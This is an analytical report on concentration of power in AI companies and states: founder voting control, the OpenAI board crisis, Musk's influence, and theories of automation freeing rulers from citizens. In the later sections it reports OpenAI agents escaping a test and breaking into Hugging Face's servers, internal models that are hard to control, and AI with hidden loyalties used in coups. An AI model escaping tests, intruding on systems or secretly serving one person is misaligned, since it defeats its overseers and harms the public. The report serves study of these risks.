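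Founders can keep a majority of the votes while owning little of the company if their shares carry extra votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares and the founder owns 13. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and the rest carry one, the founder has 130 of 217 votes, or 60 percent. Under this arrangement, a founder needs just over 1/11 of the shares, or about 9 percent, for a majority.

Mark Zuckerberg controls more than 61 percent of Meta's votes, according to a shareholder resolution in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. *Meta AGM Results* records that a May 2026 proposal on Meta's share structure won only 26.5 percent of the vote. Shares with ten votes each had about 3.4 billion of the 5.2 billion votes represented at the meeting, according to the company filing that Boardroom Alpha reproduces. If all of those votes opposed the proposal, it must have won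 nearly four fifths of the remaining votes.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control about 52 percent of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Neither has a majority alone, but together they can replace the board that employs the chief executive, a position neither of them holds.

Elon Musk has the firmest control. He holds 85.1 percent of the votes at SpaceX, which has bought xAI and with it the social network X, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). He owns 93.6 percent of the shares that carry ten votes each and 12.3 percent of those that carry one, according to investingLive (2026). Before SpaceX published its rules, the Californian pension fund CalPERS and two New York officials objected to half a dozen provisions they had read about in the press.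 The filing contained all of them, according to Fortune (2026).

At Tesla, where every share has one vote, Musk holds far less than a majority and has relied on being hard to replace. In January 2024 he wrote that he would prefer to build AI and robotics products outside Tesla unless he had about 25 percent of its votes. In 2025 shareholders approved a package of new shares for him worth up to $1 trillion.

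Investors often accept weak voting rights because they want a stake in the company. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Since 1980, technology companies with multiple share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This doesn't show that founder control improves performance, because the founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can insist on it.

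### OpenAI after the dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and investors had no vote. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Many were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and they would have lost the proceeds if the company had collapsed.

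Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff. A better-prepared board might have succeeded, since this one gave employees almost no explanation and told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement.

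In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the corporation but can appoint and remove all its directors. An agreement with California's attorney general lets the foundation's safety committee stop the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. Ordinarily, though, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

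Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board, so they partly supervise themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it would be "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the corporation's meetings without a vote.

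### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between two groups. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares.

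The special share lets the founders keep control while owning very little of the company's stock. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly owned about 2 percent before the company went public in November 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. If most of the founders cannot agree, the special share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The share expires once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

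If the trust's four directors agreed, they could outvote the others and dismiss Amodei. But the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that, in early October 2026, one of the four seats had been empty since May. The remaining three directors could not have dismissed him without a vote from someone the trust had not chosen.

The trustees choose their own successors, so neither shareholders nor the public can replace them. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Stokel-Walker reports that the law professor Kevin Frazier called the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

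Other people can also override the trust. In June 2026, before the new charter, a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trustees would need enough of the staff on their side to win a serious dispute with the founders. In OpenAI's dispute, the staff supported the chief executive.

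| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Has anyone used this power? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A board that Zuckerberg's votes elect | No |
| Alphabet | A board that Page and Brin can elect together | Not since they stepped back in 2019 |
| SpaceX | A board that Musk's votes elect | No |
| OpenAI | A board that the foundation appoints | Yes, in 2023 under the old structure, but the decision lasted four days |
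| Anthropic | A board on which the trust elects the majority | No |

In a February 2026 interview, Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in his industry, which he said had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) adds that Amodei and his co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. This wouldn't reduce their voting power, because the special share keeps its 50.1 percent of the votes however much other stock they give away. The founders defend the arrangement by arguing that investors with a majority could force Anthropic to put profit before safety. This worry is reasonable, but it is a better argument for protecting the company from investors than for giving the votes to the founders, who also profit when the company grows.

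### Musk and Starlink

Musk controls more kinds of infrastructure than any other technology executive. Ukraine's army began to rely on SpaceX's Starlink satellites within days of the Russian invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, and the drones lost their connection.

Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk (2023) originally said that he had secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast during the operation. Within days of publication, Isaacson corrected this, saying that coverage there had never been on, that the Ukrainians had wrongly assumed it was, and that Musk had refused their urgent request to activate it. Musk confirmed the refusal and said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He has also said that he would have obeyed an order from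 President Biden but never received one.

In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Musk had ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine, including Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. According to the report, at least a hundred terminals went dark and troops lost contact with one another. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong. Musk's refusal over Crimea is well established, but the evidence for the Kherson order comes from anonymous sources.

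Even on the undisputed facts, Musk, a private citizen, decided whether an army could carry out an attack. In March 2025 he wrote of the Ukrainians' reliance on Starlink that "their entire front line would collapse if I turned it off", and then promised never to do so. Poland was paying for many of the terminals, but that gave it no control over the satellites. The Pentagon had signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine in 2023, which gave the American government more say than it had when Musk was donating or selling the service directly.

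### X and the government post

Musk bought Twitter, now called X, for $44 billion in October 2022. In February 2023 the newsletter *Platformer* reported that engineers had multiplied the ranking of Musk's posts by 1,000 after one of them attracted less attention than a post by President Biden. X also gave him a way to influence what an AI model tells people. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI that people use to check facts, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as immigration. xAI said the model had been searching for the company's likely views, and changed the model's instructions. Nobody has shown that Musk asked for this behaviour.

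In January 2025, after spending money on Trump's campaign, Musk took charge of the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House project to cut spending and staff. His team gained access to federal payment and personnel systems and helped dismantle the American foreign aid agency, USAID. The White House said Musk would step aside from anything involving his own companies, but largely let him decide when to do so. In March, a federal judge found that Musk had probably exercised the powers of an office without being properly appointed to it. An appeals court suspended the ruling the same month.

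Musk advised President Trump on which agencies to shrink while some of those agencies regulated or paid his companies. This is the clearest American case of one person holding economic power, political power and power over information at the same time. Of the three, his political power was the easiest to lose, because his position in government depended entirely on Trump.

### The break with Trump

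Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and attacked Trump's tax and spending bill within days. On 5 June Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Tesla's shares fell 14 percent that day, cutting the company's value by about $150 billion. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon capsule, which was then the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours.

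Congress passed the bill a month later, which ended the $7,500 tax credit for buyers of electric cars. Musk announced a new political party but soon lost interest in it. Trump did not cancel the contracts. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided that the Defense Department and NASA could not do without most of them.

Trump could take away Musk's political power immediately and lower his companies' value with a few posts, but he could not quickly replace Musk's rockets. SpaceX could probably have survived without federal contracts, since the division that includes Starlink brought in $11.4 billion of the company's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). But it could not launch rockets or use radio frequencies without federal licences. Neither man carried out his main threat, so it is unclear who would have won, but the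 quarrel showed that each could seriously harm the other and that both preferred to stop.

Trump also never tried to remove Musk from his companies, as Chinese officials had done with Jack Ma at Ant. The two men had reconciled by late 2025, and in May 2026 Musk was one of the executives who persuaded Trump to postpone his AI order. Weeks before the break, Bremmer had used Musk as his main example of technology leaders fusing with the state. The reconciliation partly supports Bremmer's view, because Musk regained influence without a government post, but that influence depended on personal access that Trump could withdraw.

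### Staff as a check

Employees can restrain an owner because the owner needs their work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. But the protest did little to change what the military could do, because the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. By 2025 Google was selling AI to the Pentagon again.

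Employees who want to warn the public take a personal risk. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a right to warn about AI risks. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, while many dangerous uses of AI are legal.

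A California law, SB 53, has partly filled this gap since January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not clearly protect someone who gives the same information to a journalist or an outside researcher.

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak said that OpenAI had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure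 AI models can still be monitored. In their letter, the three researchers say that he removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI gives a different account, calling the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not describe the violations in detail. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about confidential information while doing useful safety work. A company also has good reasons to keep some details secret, such as weaknesses that hackers could exploit. But OpenAI wrote the policies,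 investigated the researchers and decided on the punishment, and outsiders cannot check whether it applies the same rules to staff who share information for commercial reasons.

The researchers feared that the way OpenAI discussed their dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI could replace three people, but it could not have replaced the more than 700 employees who revolted in 2023. Employees are therefore a strong check only when most of them act together, and that revolt, the largest at an AI company so far, restored a chief executive whom the board had tried to remove.

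## How automation could free rulers and owners from needing other people

OpenAI's employees could reverse their board's decision in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. Rulers similarly depend on soldiers to carry out orders, officials to collect taxes, and workers to produce taxable income. If AI systems and robots could do these jobs, rulers and company owners might need almost no one's cooperation.

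### Arendt on power and violence

*Reflections on Violence*, by the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), separates power from violence. In her view, power belongs to people who act together, so it always depends on numbers, while violence depends on instruments, such as guns, and a few people can use it against many. Her definition of power is narrower than Weber's. A dictator who ruled entirely through machines would have power in Weber's sense, because he could get his way despite resistance, but not in Arendt's.

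Governments have always had far better weapons than their citizens, yet some revolutions succeed. Arendt explained that this advantage lasts only while soldiers and police obey. In the Hungarian uprising of 1956, weapons changed hands within hours. When student protests shook the French state in 1968, President Charles de Gaulle travelled to see his generals and won their support with concessions, because orders would not have been enough. Arendt believed no government had ever relied on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, by letting one man destroy whomever he pleased at the push of a button.

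### How many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory concerns how the number of people a ruler depends on affects everyone else. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) defines the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing leaders. The winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support a leader needs to stay in power. It may include millions of voters in a democracy, but only some generals and security chiefs in a dictatorship.

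Leaders can reward their supporters with private goods, such as cash or well-paid jobs, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water. Suppose a public good costs 500 and is worth 1 to each person in the country, while buying the same loyalty privately costs 1 per supporter. For a ruler who needs 10,000 supporters, the public good is much cheaper than paying them 10,000. An equally selfish ruler who needs only 100 can pay them 100 and save 400, but in a country of a million people, this withholds something worth a million to the population.

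Now suppose that machines gradually replace the 10,000 supporters.

| Share of supporters replaced | Supporters still needed | Cost of paying them | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 | Public good |
| 90 percent | 1,000 | 1,000 | Public good |
| 95 percent | 500 | 500 | Either |
| 96 percent | 400 | 400 | Private payments |
| 99 percent | 100 | 100 | Private payments |

The population loses nothing until machines have replaced 95 percent of the supporters, and then it loses the public good all at once. Real governments provide many public goods at different costs, so the losses would probably come in stages. Still, people might see little harm from early automation and wrongly conclude that later automation would be harmless too.

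How much a ruler must pay supporters to stay loyal also depends on how easily the ruler can replace them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a lecture on types of government and war, explains that anyone who defects to a challenger risks being left out of the challenger's coalition. If a coalition has W members drawn from a selectorate of S people, the chance of joining a future coalition is W/S. With 100 members drawn from 10,000 people, that chance is 1 percent, so the ruler can pay supporters little and still keep them loyal.

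This creates a problem for a ruler with an automated army. If only six engineers can run the army and the ruler needs five of them, a defector has a five in six chance of serving the next ruler, so the engineers can demand a lot for their loyalty. The ruler might be safer with thousands of interchangeable soldiers, unless AI could do the engineers' work too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that if AI obedient to a dictator ran the main functions of the state, the dictator would no longer need supporters who could desert. But the dictator would have to be sure that the AI obeyed him rather than its developer or its own goals.

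The theory can also apply to companies. According to the blog Farnam Street, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith place most listed companies on the dictatorship side of their scale because a handful of people usually decide whether a chief executive keeps the job. Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at SpaceX each have enough votes to decide this alone. They still need employees, customers and government cooperation, but automation could greatly reduce their need for employees.

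### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose influence without anyone plotting to take it. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, although nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also simply because the systems cannot run without their labour and thought. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

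Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and most of them get their money by working. If AI could do their jobs more cheaply, companies that kept human staff would lose business to companies that did not. Workers would lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what companies produce. Firms and students might also stop paying for training in skills that AI seemed about to acquire, which would make AI replace workers sooner.

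In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might live comfortably, perhaps on government payments, but have little say in how society uses its resources. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and many people could not afford necessities even as the economy grew.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such an ideology going without human followers. The main example so far is Sydney, an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, and their writing became training data. Unrelated AI models could then easily imitate Sydney. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge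 that this did little harm.

States have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in the security forces, and write and apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. In South Korea and Taiwan, for example, autocratic governments invested in education, which helped bring about democracy two generations later. With AI, a state could get its revenue from AI companies, stop protests before they spread, and pass laws too complex for citizens to understand. Elections might continue but have less and less influence on what the state does.

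One of these systems may not be able to correct the others. Suppose people lose their jobs and vote for a government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens who once funded the government would now live on its money, and officials could threaten to stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because people would depend more on the state to serve their interests just as the state needed them less. A payment that replaced wages would be large enough to create such dependence, though the $1,000 a year that Senator Sanders promised would not. AI companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby against the tax, much as tobacco companies lobbied against regulation.

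### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares income from AI with income from oil. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing what its citizens produce. Drago and Laine argue that governments invest in people because people produce taxable income and can threaten a government's hold on power. If AI companies supplied most of a government's income, the first reason would disappear.

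That reason can make even a ruler with few supporters provide public goods. Suppose the public good in the earlier example were a school system that cost 500 and raised tax receipts by 600. The ruler who needs only 100 supporters would build it too, because it would bring in more than it cost. If machines then did the work that the schools prepared people for, the extra 600 would disappear and the ruler would go back to private payments.

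Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the oil curse, because AI does not run out and could replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers. Oil states still need people to guard the wells and run the ministries, so their history can show whether governments neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need, but not how governments would treat citizens they didn't need at all.

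### What oil did to democracy

Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In a review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. But many studies compared oil-rich countries with other countries, which may differ in ways unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, has more oil and less democracy than Denmark, but also a different history and different neighbours.

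Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared countries with their own past, using data that went back to 1800. In simplified form, this kind of analysis assumes that

democracy score = country's usual level + worldwide change that year + β × resource income.

The first term accounts for everything about a country that stays the same, and the second for changes that affect all countries at once. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic as its oil income rises, so β should be negative. Haber and Menaldo found that dependence on oil and minerals did not undermine democracy or make transitions to it less complete.

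Andersen and Ross (2012) re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. The published version concludes that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. During the 1970s, governments in developing countries took control of oil income that foreign companies had been keeping. This change is a good reason to divide the data at that point, although dividing data by period can produce a misleading pattern by chance. The change also fits the theory, since oil can free a government from depending on taxpayers only if the government receives the money.

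Governments don't yet receive much money from AI. Anthropic's entire annualised revenue in May 2026, about $47 billion, would have covered less than 1 percent of the US federal budget. According to Drago and Laine, oil supplies about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If the oil comparison holds, AI could free the owners of AI companies from needing other people well before it frees the American government.

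The evidence is also mostly about how long autocracies last, not about established democracies collapsing. It therefore gives more support to the worry that AI income could help China's government stay in power than to the prediction that the United States will become a dictatorship.

Norway shows that a democracy can survive large oil revenues. It had been a stable democracy with a competent civil service for decades before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. Its government invested much of the income in a fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. A model described by Princeton's Andlinger Center suggests that regions with more human and social capital before extraction begins are much more likely to escape the resource curse, although a later economic shock can still trap them in it.

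Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is one of the world's poorest countries despite its vast mineral wealth. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected in a comment that the two countries differ in too many ways to show that institutions made the difference. The objection is fair, because Norway's example disproves the claim that resource income always ruins a democracy but does not on its own show why Norway escaped. Norway's government has also continued to tax workers and rely on human police and soldiers, so it has never faced the situation that Drago and Laine fear.

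Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under one autocrat. Both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, found that oil-rich autocrats built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan took power during a rebellion in Dhofar province. Drago and Laine worry that automated surveillance and cheap drones would remove this threat, so a selfish ruler would no longer have a reason to be generous.

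### What people would still have

Governments that lose elections usually leave office partly because they cannot count on soldiers and officials to help them stay. Obedient machines might help them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But a vote can remove a government only if the government leaves office when it loses.

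People would also keep their property, and anyone with enough shares in AI companies could live well without a job. But many people own few shares or none, and owners need courts and police to protect what they have. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens when a small elite controls the computing power that AI depends on. In the model, the elite stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent of people, even if the AI does not share human goals. Meanwhile, most people can become worse off, which averages may hide. If 1,000 people started with equal incomes, and 10 of them then had 50 times as much while the other 990 had 80 percent as much, average income would rise by 29 percent.

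If votes and property failed to protect people, they might revolt. But Arendt argued that revolts succeed when the armed forces stop obeying. Protesters cannot appeal to the conscience of an army of machines, though they could cut its power lines or persuade its engineers to stop work. Most rulers would also have to buy advanced chips from abroad, so automating an army could make them depend less on their own citizens but more on foreign suppliers.

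Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, doubts that democracy would outlast the conditions that produced it. He suggests that industrialisation may have helped democracy to spread, and that automation could reverse the trend by making labour less valuable and giving elites more reason to fear demands for redistribution. He thinks dictatorship is more likely than not to become the usual form of government again. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, also warns that the conditions behind modern democracy may not last.

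Pensioners are evidence against a simple version of this view, in which governments abandon people as soon as they stop being productive. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet democracies let them vote and spend large sums on them. They may be a special case, because most workers have older relatives and expect to retire themselves.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for considering only the feedback that makes disempowerment worse. In his view, they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although history suggests that people would organise and fight back. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before such AI exists. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but resistance can fail, especially if it comes late. Strikes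 work best while employers still need workers, and people may not feel the harm until that time has passed.

AI can also help citizens by explaining laws, drafting appeals and searching thousands of pages of government records. This partly answers the worry that laws will become too complex to understand. Citizens can run open-weight models on their own computers, but a government can run the same models with far more computing power and data. AI would strengthen citizens against the government only if it helped them more than it helped the government. Even then, the appeals it drafts would be useless if officials could ignore the courts.

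### What machines have replaced so far

Automated surveillance is already common, but people still act on its results. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live facial recognition, and its officers made 962 arrests as a result, according to the force. The Chinese studies of facial recognition also concern police forces that bought the technology but still used officers. Such tools may reduce the number of officers a government needs, but neither case shows by how much.

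From 2016, an Australian scheme nicknamed Robodebt automated decisions that officials used to make. It calculated welfare recipients' supposed debts by averaging their annual income, with little checking by staff. The method was unlawful and often wrong, and the software applied it to hundreds of thousands of people. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts. Robodebt used simple software, not AI, but it shows how much harm a state can do once officials no longer examine each case. Lawsuits and public pressure were still able to stop it.

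Armies are beginning to replace soldiers at the front with machines. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots, although soldiers controlled them remotely. Trump and Xi have agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but this would do little to preserve the kind of power Arendt described, because a ruler might need only one loyal officer to approve the targets.

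The best statistics are about work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calculates that workers received 52.8 percent of output as pay and benefits in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the share in the third quarter was 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier, a fall of slightly less than one percentage point. Kulveit and colleagues say labour's share has been stable at around 60 percent for more than a century, but they use a different series covering the whole economy.

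Most of the decline in workers' share of income happened before today's AI. The share was 66.2 percent in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026) and 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. The economist Gregory Daco attributes the recent gap between profits and pay mainly to older automation, cost-cutting and investment (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026). But he thinks the share could fall below 50 percent if a few firms keep most of the gains.

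Labour's share of income also does not show whether employers could manage without workers. Air traffic controllers receive a tiny part of national income, but airlines cannot fly without them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also measuring AI's share of output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These figures would be more informative, but even if both were high, a government or company could still depend completely on the few people whose work AI could not do.

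## How a lead in AI could become lasting control, and how likely that is

A ruler with obedient machines might no longer need citizens, but would still face other rulers and companies with machines of their own. To gain lasting control over most of humanity, one group would probably have to get far ahead in AI and use its lead before the others caught up.

### How a three-month lead could grow

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, doubts that they would stay this close during an intelligence explosion. Cotra argues that if AI greatly sped up AI research, a lead of a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability than it does now.

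If the leader is L months ahead and capability doubles every D months, the leader's models are 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower's. The table applies this formula to a three-month lead.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| Six months | 1.4 times |
| Three months | 2 times |
| One month | 8 times |
| Two weeks | About 90 times |

These numbers are only an illustration. AI capability has no natural unit, and a model that is 90 times better on some measure may not be 90 times more useful for winning a war or running a country. The formula also assumes the follower goes through the same growth exactly three months later. The follower could fall further behind if the leader bought up the available chips, or catch up sooner if researchers changed jobs and took their ideas with them.

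A large advantage also takes time to build. Suppose the leader starts doubling its capability every two weeks but hits a limit after six weeks, and the follower later hits the same limit. The leader would be about ten times ahead after the six weeks, and the follower would draw level three months later. The lead would last only if the leader used those months to stop others from catching up.

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a work in progress from the research group Forethought, describes how a lead in AI could become lasting control. A project with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, might quickly automate nearly the whole economy, build its own army and prevent anyone else from developing similar AI. Forethought calls this scenario speculative. It would depend on how fast AI improved, how long the rapid progress lasted, and how much the project could do without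 outside suppliers.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence about the speed of AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

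Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this estimate. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

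METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

At twice the earlier pace, a three-month lead is worth as much as a six-month lead used to be. In the table, this moves the leader from 1.4 times the follower's level to 2 times. That is still far below 90 times, but the pace could keep rising.

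Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must already be helping Anthropic's researchers. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. AI improves through both more training compute and better software. She calculates that if the two had contributed equally and compute growth did not speed up, software would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

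Better software in turn requires both researchers' work and chips to test their ideas. If software progress is proportional to the square root of each, tripling it with the same chips takes 3², or nine, times as much research labour. Cotra raises this figure slightly because new ideas get harder to find, and suggests that AI now lets Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a similar speed-up, of about twelve times.

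The same square root limits how far the acceleration can go. If Anthropic got no additional chips for experiments, another tenfold increase in research labour would make software progress only about 3.2 times as fast, and harder problems would offset part of that gain. Cotra warns that naively extending the current trend implies superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders cannot check this finding because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

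In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. It also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety research and making models more capable. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed.

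Part of the acceleration is visible only in models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz reports that including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Axios reported on 24 November that both Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. According to press reports, the government's review framework applies before a model's release, so a company that never released its best model might never have to submit it.

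Axios also reported that these models had been hard to control in internal tests. This is dangerous in other ways, but it makes a takeover by the companies' leaders less likely, because they would need the AI to follow their orders.

### How AI could help a small group take power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider AI that is better than the best human experts in areas such as strategy, hacking and weapons development. They identify three risk factors: AI loyal to an institution's leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI.

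AI loyal to a leader would be especially useful to a president who wanted to stay in office illegally, because it could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but fear that competition with other countries will hurry them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that with such weapons too few people would have their "fingers on the button", according to The Decoder.

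Hidden loyalties would be harder to guard against. A model could appear to follow the law while secretly working for one person. Davidson and colleagues consider the leaders of AI companies the greatest danger here, because they control how models are made and because a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation of AI to the next. There is no public evidence that any company has built a hidden loyalty into a model. Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions were a much milder problem, and users noticed them within days.

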